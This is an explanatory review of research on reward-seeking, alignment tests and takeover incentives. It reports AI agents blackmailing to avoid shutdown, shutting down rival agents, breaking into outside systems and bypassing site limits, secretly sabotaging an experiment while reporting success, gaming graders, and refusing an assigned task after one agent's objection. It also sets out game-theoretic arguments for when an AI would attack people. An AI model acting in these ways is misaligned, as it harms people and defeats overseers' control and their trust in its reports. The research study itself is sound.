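An AI system is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader will reward. The grader is whatever scores its work, usually a program. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because an agent that wants to help the user and one that wants a high score behave the same way when the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing what models believed about the grader.

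The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, a grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code, while users preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then used double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap of 50 percentage points would show that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe both preferences because a model trying to please users might otherwise treat the grader's preference as theirs.

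Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The conflicts were between pairs of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Testing three neutral habits of coding style with all six pairs, in both directions, required 36 retrained copies of each version. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little between versions.

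They then tested honesty by making a model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The table shows how often models broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They made it honest when it believed honesty would score well. The gap in honesty between the two beliefs grew from 16 points early in training to 78 points late in training. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

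The method also passed a check on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to cheat on tests. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that Redwood had also judged Kimi less inclined to cheat.

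This is good evidence that one run of reinforcement learning made a model more sensitive to its grader, but weaker evidence about AI agents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two, and the o3 versions had not had the safety training that companies give models before release. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The different result might be due to the amount or type of training, or to something peculiar to o3.

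The experiment also didn't vary how long rewards were delayed. The later versions of o3 had received more reinforcement learning, which doesn't mean that each reward took longer to arrive.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Variety in training might matter more than how long the reward is delayed. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

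Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts. If they all involve the same kind of task, the agent gets 100,000 chances to learn tricks for that task. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, the agent gets only 1,000 chances to learn the tricks for each kind. But working out what the grader will check is useful in all 100, so the agent still gets up to 100,000 chances to improve at that.

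In the essay's simple mathematical model, an agent can approach each task by thinking about the reward or by using skills specific to the task. The approach that scores better becomes more common, and the agent improves faster at the approach it uses more. Thinking about reward can become dominant if it scores better from the start or if the agent gets better at it quickly. Enough variety among tasks can make it dominant even if it was initially rare, as long as it has an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

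The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that an agent that gets better at programming in the ordinary way gets no better at programming for the sake of reward. One reader objected that arithmetic also works across many tasks without being reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user wants applies to every task, just as reward-seeking does, so a variety of tasks alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders make mistakes. If 2% of coding tasks have tests that accept a fake solution, an agent that studies the tests can pass some that an honest agent fails.

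Training can also spread good traits. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, designed to reward beneficial behaviour, improved results on dozens of alignment tests, including in areas the training had not covered. This doesn't rule out reward-seeking because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker may also do well on alignment tests by trying to do what the tester will approve of.

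### Wanting reward, resources or rank

An agent that wants a high score doesn't necessarily want power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on its current task. Such an agent might cheat on a software test, but it would have no use for a data centre it could control only after the test ended. It would also have no reason to care whether it outranked the person who assigned the task, unless rank affected its score. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that a wish for reward may even take few resources to satisfy.

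Other agents might seek reward as a means to something else. Suppose an agent wants to run a company's computer systems next year and expects developers to retrain it if it scores badly now. It has reason to score well until it gets the job. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* helps explain why training might not separate such agents from those that seek reward for its own sake. On its account, training strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to rewarded actions, so agents with different motives can earn the same score. Which motive an agent ends up with then depends a good deal on how common each was before training. Højmark's measurements don't separate these motives either, because agents with either one would follow the grader.

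In the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one contributor doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, and thinks it wants to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding work. The contributor still expects that reinforcement learning could make more capable systems at least partly motivated by doing well in training.

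An agent that wants only reward could still end up in a struggle with people over power if it found controlling the grader easier than doing the work. To protect a high score, it might want to stop people from correcting the grader, which would require authority over them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats human disempowerment as a possible result of such motives, but calls its analysis inherently speculative. No experiment described here has found an agent that wants rank for its own sake. If agents do challenge the social hierarchy, it is more likely to be because people's authority blocks something else the agents want.

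### Experiments that would isolate delay

In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends whose effects it wants to study. To isolate the effect of delayed reward, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of compute, scoring some copies after every ten steps and others only after 1,000. They could then give all the copies new tasks in which they could acquire computing power they didn't need. If the copies with late scores took more of it, and the result held across several models, delay would probably be part of the cause. If all the copies took the same amount, the amount or variety of training would be a more likely cause.

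A second experiment could separate wanting reward from wanting resources. Researchers could use invented documents to teach one copy of a model that, when the task ends, it will keep any chips it has acquired. They could teach another copy that it will lose the chips as soon as its work is scored. Both copies would also learn that the number of chips they take doesn't affect their score. An agent that wanted only a high score on the current task would take about as many chips in either case. If the first copy took many more, it would seem to want something that lasts beyond the score. Researchers could test for an interest in rank in the same way, by replacing the chips with authority over other agents.

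Telling the models these things in a prompt might not work. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models, including GPT-5.5, recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. Training on documents reduces this problem but requires access to the model's parameters. Tracking how a motive develops also requires versions of the model saved during training. Outside researchers have both for open models such as Olmo 3, but they need the developer's cooperation to study the most capable systems.

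## How AI agents behave when overworked, restricted or facing replacement

Training shapes an AI agent's tendencies, but its treatment on the job may also affect what it does. Human workers have gone on strike over pointless drudgery and threats of dismissal. In February 2026, the political economist Andrew Hall, with Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, reported an experiment in Free Systems on whether AI agents respond similarly. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* tested fairly directly whether agents object to their place in a hierarchy, but it measured only the views they expressed.

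### Rejected work and political opinions

The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and asked it to summarise a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things:

- the work: a manager either accepted the summary quickly, with clear feedback, or rejected adequate summaries for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong
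- the pay: the workers received equal credits, or unequal credits based on performance, on a coin flip or on a rule that favoured a system with a human operator
- the manager's tone: respectful or curt
- the stakes: half of the agents heard that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced"

These conditions make 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards, each agent answered survey questions about unions, inequality, redistribution and whether the system was legitimate, using a scale from 1 to 7.

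Agents whose work the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the system. The shift was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most about 0.3 points. It was largest in Sonnet 4.5, at 0.6 standard deviations. At that size, in a random pair of sessions, one from each condition, the agent with the rejected work would express less faith about two times in three. Sonnet also became more favourable to unions and redistribution, but the other two models did not.

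Pay and treatment made no large difference, so Futurism's report that agents began complaining after threats of increasingly cruel punishment is misleading about the main result. "Overwork" is also imprecise, because the agents faced arbitrary rejection as well as extra work. A third group given clear reasons in each of six rounds of revision would have shown whether the rejection or the extra work mattered.

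Agents normally forget a session when it ends, so developers often let them write notes for later sessions. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write such notes and gave the notes to new agents doing the easier work. The new agents expressed more radical views on average when their notes came from the harsh condition. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. In one note, a Gemini agent advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Free Systems calls this follow-up preliminary because it was small.

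Neither experiment tested whether agents would refuse work, do it badly or sabotage it, and an agent that expresses support for radically restructuring society may still do its work reliably.

### From dislike to refusal

Nobody seems to have published a replication yet. In the closest later study, *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of text. The gap was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers deliberately trained this preference, since many customers want AI precisely for tedious work.

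Choosing to sort 20 words instead of 40 is much less drastic than going on strike. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect.

*Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes an episode from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in which agents came closer to a strike. Anthropic had assigned several agents to find training data that could make models misbehave and that human reviewers would probably miss. After three days, a supervisor investigated why progress was slow. One agent had written in a shared notebook that it felt "discomfort" about evading safety monitoring, and the others had then also refused the task.

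This episode shows that an objection can spread through notes and stop work. But the agents objected to the task's purpose, not to their workload or treatment. Developers also want models to be reluctant to undermine safety monitoring. Anthropic still found the episode worrying because the same pattern could cause more serious problems if it became widespread.

### Replacement and restriction in simulated companies

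In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models worked as agents in simulated companies and faced shutdown or replacement. Models from several developers blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In other scenarios, they took harmful actions involving corporate espionage and murder. No real person was at risk, and the tests did not show how often agents would behave this way in an ordinary company.

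*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports newer simulations. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader overrules the agent and restricts where it can post. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 times in secret. In one secret case, it made the experiment ineffective, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

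Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once. Open interference was more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in seven, but both told the team. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these results, because they searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted this one using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in particular.

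In one real case, a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in unintended ways. Claude accessed data that required an access token or a fee, bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool, ran commands on a server that had a basic software flaw, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

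In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted a local police department about a homicide and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

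Other incidents in 2026 were more serious. In a September assessment, Anthropic examined four in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of those tests in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

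### Role-play, the assigned task or a lasting goal

One of three possible explanations for this behaviour is role-play. Hall, quoted in Futurism, thinks the models' response to overwork occurred at "more of a role-playing level". Models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including complaints about bad jobs, and he hypothesises that unexplained rejection pushes a model into the persona of someone with an unpleasant job.

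Another explanation is that an agent is only pursuing its assigned task and treats a restriction or a shutdown as an obstacle. Reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, would produce much the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards finishing the task. A more worrying possibility is that the agent has a lasting goal of its own, such as survival, which it would pursue even when that interferes with the task.

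Suppose an agent that processes invoices learns that the company will replace it on Friday, and it tries to prevent this. Changing the situation could help show why:

| Change | If it is playing a role | If it is pursuing the task | If it has a lasting wish to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's emails are dull and undramatic | It resists less | It still resists | It still resists |
| The replacement will process the invoices equally well | It may still resist | It stops resisting | It still resists |
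| The agent moves to an unrelated task before Friday | It stops when the story ends | It stops resisting | It still resists |

These explanations can overlap. A model that played a self-preserving AI in every situation would be hard to distinguish from one that wanted to survive.

Role-play is the explanation that best fits the overwork experiment. If the models had a strong wish to survive, the threat of replacement should have mattered more than a few rejected summaries, although a survey about politics is not an ideal test for such a wish. Role-play may also explain the blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and that Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way. This only moderately supports the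 role-play explanation, because the newer training could also have suppressed a real goal or taught the models to recognise a well-known kind of test.

The incidents on real systems look more like the pursuit of an assigned task. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task in the four break-ins. It did find recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

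AI agents can come into conflict even over a dull task. 凤凰网 describes an experiment in which Anthropic accidentally made several agents share files, tools and a limited allowance of computing services while they solved mathematics problems. Some agents shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic regards this as destructive behaviour in pursuit of goals people had assigned. The behaviour required no goal beyond solving the problems, and it is close to what premise 4 of the argument about hierarchy predicts.

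Gemini's secret interference is harder to explain this way, because the agent undermined its assigned work. The scenario gave it a record of its own earlier objections, so it may have continued the character in that record. It may also have had a real preference about how developers treat models. The attack on the matplotlib volunteer is similarly ambiguous, since it could have been a performance of wounded pride or a tactic to get the code accepted.

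None of these cases is good evidence that an agent has a lasting wish for survival or higher rank. The aversion to tedious work, such as alphabetical lists, is more likely to be a lasting preference, because it appeared across many models and nobody seems to have trained it deliberately. Even so, that aversion gives an agent little reason to seize power.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Upstox, an Indian brokerage with a news service, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected scrutiny. In another Anthropic experiment, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat for reward cheated less when the task was labelled as a test for cheating.

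Claude Mythos 5 may show the opposite effect. In one of the four break-ins, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. In July Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Researchers then edited the record of the incident and ran the model again from various points in it. Clearer signs that the systems were real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

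It is also hard to tell which agents suspect they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility in 12 of its 20 runs in the laboratory scenario. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. It may also have suspected a test in some of those eight runs without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

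In the overwork experiment, Free Systems saw clear signs in some agents' writing that the agents knew they were being tested. Those agents may have guessed that the researchers were looking for discontent. Wang and colleagues think their results are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model has no obvious "right" answer when choosing between writing 16 metaphors and 32.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) argues that test awareness would undermine safety tests most if a model were dangerously misaligned. He also expects models to rely on personas when they are uncertain about a situation and to act more strategically when they understand it well. If this conjecture is right, evidence of role-play in today's agents may be a poor guide to how more capable ones will behave.

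### What role-play could change at work

An agent that is only playing the role of an aggrieved worker can still decide things the way that worker would. Free Systems gives the examples of agents that decide insurance claims, shortlist job applicants or draft budgets. If an insurer's agents decided 10,000 claims a month and harsh feedback from a manager changed 1% of their decisions, 100 claims a month would be decided differently.

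Copies of one model could also react more uniformly than people do. If a company treats 1,000 clerks badly, some will quit, some will complain and many will carry on. A thousand copies of a model might all react in the same way, and their notes could carry that reaction into later work. The company might not notice, because agents write these notes for each other and people may rarely read them.

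Giving agents clear reasons for rejecting their work would be an easy precaution, though it might not be enough. Companies could also check the agents' notes, but Free Systems warns that heavy filtering might remove information that makes the agents useful. To test whether filtering is necessary, an insurer could give the same claims to agents with notes from harsh sessions and agents with notes from easy ones. If both groups made the same decisions, the change in expressed opinions would matter much less.

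## Whether pay, contracts and property would give AI agents reason to cooperate

Better feedback might stop an agent from playing an aggrieved worker, but an agent with a lasting goal of its own would still have reason to resist a shutdown. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes changing agents' incentives by letting them make contracts, own property and sue. Other writers propose paying agents a wage or bargaining with them. All these proposals concern premise 5, since they work only if people can offer an agent something better than a chance at taking control.

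### Why each side would attack first

Salib and Goldstein consider an AGI that is partly misaligned, plans ahead and is roughly as capable as people, so it might win or lose a fight with them. Under current law, such a system would be its developer's property. Suppose it shares 40% of the developer's goals and a new version would share 80%. The developer gains by deleting the old system and giving its chips to the new one, and the police and courts will side with the developer if the old system resists. The old system therefore expects to lose everything it was working towards unless it acts first.

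The model treats people as one player and AIs as another, and lets each attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by permanently removing people's power to interfere. In each cell of this table, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is people's:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
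| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of punishment can't prevent it, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

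The exact payoffs don't matter as long as their order stays the same, but that order is an assumption. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, perhaps because it would destroy so much, each side would do best to leave a peaceful opponent alone. Peace could then last without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

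### Why a ban on deletion might not be enough

Lawmakers could forbid companies to delete an AI or change its goals, but still let them put it to work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this ban keeps the peace. If people exploit the AI and it obeys, it now gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight. People get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

The ban fails if a surprise attack was originally worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because people and the AI then have only 3,999 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey. People need more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone, which would give it an opportunity to attack. Together they need more than 4,000, so no division satisfies both.

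An AI would also have trouble trusting the ban. The owner loses out from whatever protection the AI gets, so owners would have reason to lobby for repeal. And if people expect AIs to be much stronger in five years, they have reason to attack now, whatever the law says. An AI that foresees this has reason to attack sooner.

### How trade could be worth more than victory

A ban on deletion would benefit the AI at people's expense, but trade can benefit both. For example, an AI could design a vaccine for a hospital in exchange for chip time for its own project. Under current law, though, the hospital could take the design and refuse to provide the chip time, and even if the hospital did provide it, the AI's owner could confiscate it. A right to make contracts would let the AI take the hospital to court, and a right to own property would let it keep the chip time. It would also need a right to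 sue anyone who damaged it, since people could otherwise demand free work by threatening to destroy it.

Humans and AI agents could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, and the two sides can make many of them. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

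This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required, but that is true only for a patient agent. If γ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth

3/(1 − γ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an agent that discounts the future by more than about 20% a year would prefer to attack. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3% a year. Frequent trade makes the condition much easier to meet, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements.

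Trade must also have no known end if it is to give an AI reason to cooperate. As the last trade approached, the AI would have less and less to lose by attacking. If it could keep what it had already earned, it would attack before the end, and people who foresaw this would attack even earlier.

Even when trade can continue indefinitely, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, because an AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking than by trading. For example, if continued trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it should trade if it sees a better than one-in-six chance that people will trade too. If continued trade is worth only 6,000, it needs a better than even chance. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant rights early, while AIs are still weak enough for people to exploit. People would then be giving up the profit from exploiting them, which would show their intentions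 more convincingly than a promise.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But nobody in either study could have gained total control by striking first, so these studies are weak evidence about an AI that could.

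### A wage of ten cents a day

A much smaller benefit might be enough if the agent disliked risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. In the paper's main example, the value that an AI places on having w dollars is

1 − e^(−0.01w)

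By this formula, $100 is worth 0.63 and $400 is worth 0.98. Even owning the whole universe is worth no more than 1.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. If people promise it x dollars for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay, cooperating is worth

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

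This is more than 0.5 if x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393, so a promise of $394 is enough. That sum is the present value of all the AI's future wages. If the AI discounts later payments by 10% a year, the wage is roughly 10 cents a day.

The same formula gives the payment for other probabilities:

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Approximate payment needed |
|---|---|---|
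| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 50% | no amount is enough |
| 80% | 70% | no amount is enough |

No wage can keep this AI from rebelling if rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as the wage is to be paid. A 70% chance of receiving promised unlimited wealth is worth at most 0.7 to it, while an 80% chance of taking over is worth 0.8. A smaller wage is enough if the AI has more trust that it will be paid. Raising the chance of payment from 51% to 90% cuts the necessary sum by about four fifths.

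A risk-neutral AI, which values resources in proportion to their amount, would demand far more in return for cooperating. If it had an even chance of taking over, it would want more than half of everything, even if it were certain that people would pay. If it thought the chance of payment was 51%, it would want about 98%. People could hardly make such an offer believable, and paying it would leave the AI strong enough to take the rest.

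The scheme could work with an AI much less averse to risk than one that prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of ruling the universe, a preference that sounds absurd. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would treat bets of $1,000 almost as a risk-neutral agent would. The payment would rise from $394 to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for a very capable worker. Too much aversion to risk would cause a different problem. If the 0.01 were 1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than wait for a 51% chance of $394.

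Copies of an AI may care only about their own pay, so *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying each of them. Paying a million copies 10 cents a day each would cost $100,000 a day. If the AI turned out to be aligned, it would probably spend the money on things people value anyway.

Whether training can produce this kind of caution is uncertain. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives reasons for cautious optimism, including that developers can easily score whether a model chose the safer bet. But a model could learn to choose $40 in training because that choice earns reward, then behave differently when it has a chance to control a data centre. Højmark's experiments with o3 show that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader, so good results on small bets would not be enough to show that a model will be cautious when the stakes are high.

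The scheme also fails with AIs so powerful that they are almost sure to succeed in taking over. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that weaker systems will probably come first and be less sure of success. For example, an apparent chance to take over might be a test or might be monitored. People could pay these weaker systems to help make later ones safe.

### Payment held until people can check

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that an early schemer has as much reason as people do to fear its successor. A schemer is an AI that hides its misaligned goals and plans around its developers' safety measures. An early one has almost no chance of seizing power itself, and its developers will soon replace it with a stronger system that may have different goals.

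Suppose there is a 30% chance that a later AI will take over, and the early schemer's help would cut this to 20%. If people promised it 5% of future resources and kept their word, their expected share would rise from 70% to 76%, and the schemer's would be 4%. If the schemer thought people were only 50% likely to keep the promise, it would still expect 2%, which might well be more than it could get by sabotage. However, no company has the authority to promise 5% of the world's future resources, so realistic offers would be much smaller.

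The company would pay by donating money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until the agreed conditions were met. In return, the AI might demonstrate how it could deceive its developers, reveal security flaws it knew about and stop sabotaging safety research. Once the company had confirmed that the AI had done some of this, the AI could spend part of the money in harmless ways.

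Part of an AI's pay could be withheld for years, until people can better judge whether it kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research expects that people will eventually have much better tools for reading an AI's motives, which investigators could use to examine stored records and copies of the AI. Like deferred pay for human workers, the delay would discourage cheating. It would also give the AI a stake in people staying in control, since a successor that took over from them would be unlikely to honour the deal.

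Delayed payment gives an AI reason to cooperate only if the AI is patient. If each year of delay halved the value an AI placed on a payment, it would value $1,000 due in ten years at about $1 today.

### Why each side might doubt the other

An AI has unusually good reasons to doubt a human promise. Its developer controls almost everything it sees and often lies to it in safety tests, including those set in simulated companies where models faced replacement. A generous offer in return for confessing its real goals looks much like another test. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment.

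One proposed remedy is an honesty policy. A company would attach a special label to genuine offers, never use it on false ones, and compensate AIs it had deceived in tests. A broader promise would restrict developers more. If they could never lie to AIs at all, they would have to give up many of their current safety tests.

Small promises are easier to believe because keeping them costs a company less than faking the evidence for them. Faking a contract, a bank record and months of news coverage would cost far more than $394, but it might cost less than $1 billion.

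An AI also can't sue a company that breaks its word. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests that the company instead make a contract with named people, who promise to use the money as the AI wishes. These people could sue the company, but they might be tempted to keep the money. A reader suggested that an escrow agent could hold it while the named people judged whether the AI had earned it. Nardo now thinks an AI's trust would depend mostly on whether particular people tend to keep their promises, and less on the legal mechanism.

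People have equally good reasons to doubt an AI. They can't check a promise not to rebel until it is too late, and a deal that one copy accepts in one conversation may not bind the copies in others. Redwood Research suggests training the AI on documents about the deal so that it would know about the deal in every conversation. Another reader of Nardo's proposal objected that a sufficiently advanced AI could always gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Nardo replied that the proposal is for systems that can't yet be confident of winning, and that a believable reward makes cooperation more attractive to them.

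Both sides need less trust if the AI sells something that people can check immediately, such as a security flaw or a prompt that reliably makes other copies misbehave. But Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme more to have evidence to sell. Salib adds that confessing could still leave the AI worse off, because its developers would then probably modify it or decide not to release it. The payment would have to make up for that loss.

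### What models have done when people offered deals

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop misleading experimenters if it could object openly to a task it disliked. In some cases they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000.

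The money had no more effect than the chance to raise the objection with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. This is encouraging evidence that a model will sometimes speak up if given a way to, but it doesn't show that pay works. An AI that wants to change company policy may also value a hearing with an influential employee more than a donation. Claude 3 Opus was defending values from its training, so the result may not apply to an AI that wanted resources.

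Models have also bargained with each other. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a game in which agents could cooperate or defect, and could also apologise and pay compensation. In one set of 30 trials, GPT-5.5 paid compensation 29 times, and Gemini paid in 8 of 30 trials. Both players cooperated after every one of these payments. However, some agents talked about rebuilding trust and then defected, and one model repeatedly chose the option to pay compensation but transferred nothing. According to the paper, its examples don't show that payment caused the other player to cooperate.

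Another experiment casts doubt on any prediction based on a payoff table. In standard game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the predicted behaviour, because the choices keep their relative value. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that doing so substantially changes how often models cooperate, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

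These results suggest that current models don't respond to payoffs consistently enough for anyone to set their wages by formula. More capable agents may be more consistent. Until they are, a wage of 10 cents might have a different effect when a company offers it in another language.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade gives AI agents a reason to cooperate only while people have something useful to offer them. People could sell land, power stations and other resources, but only once. After that, they would need to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if human work becomes worthless to AIs, but they think comparative advantage could postpone that for a long time, perhaps indefinitely.

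Their argument depends on which resource the AI lacks. In their example, an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live and their work frees its chips for mathematics. It could pay them with a vaccine formula. If it is short of energy, it would have reason to seize the power supply and leave people without any, because they use energy it needs.

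Even if people have something to sell, it may be worth too little to deter AIs from conquest. Restrepo's model implies that human work would become a tiny part of an economy with vast amounts of compute. Suppose trading with people adds 1 unit a year to an AI's income, and seizing their land and power stations would add 20. The AI would lose the 1 unit from trade, so it would gain from conquest if fighting cost less than 19 units a year. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people becomes more valuable as AIs become more capable, but conquest also becomes easier. The cost of fighting may therefore deter AIs more than the prospect of losing the profits of trade.

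### Whether wealth would make AIs more dangerous

An AI that can earn money can also spend it on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to an AI that people could easily control or to one that could defeat them with almost no losses. For the AIs in between, their model predicts a fight even without rights, so at worst rights would postpone it. But postponing a fight that people might win could be disastrous if they could not win it later.

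Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose its property if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, bought weapons or tried to gain political influence. It would also have to tell regulators how it used its compute. Penalties could deter an AI that owns property because, unlike one that expects deletion, it would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They also suggest giving AIs more to lose from an attack, for example by building a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

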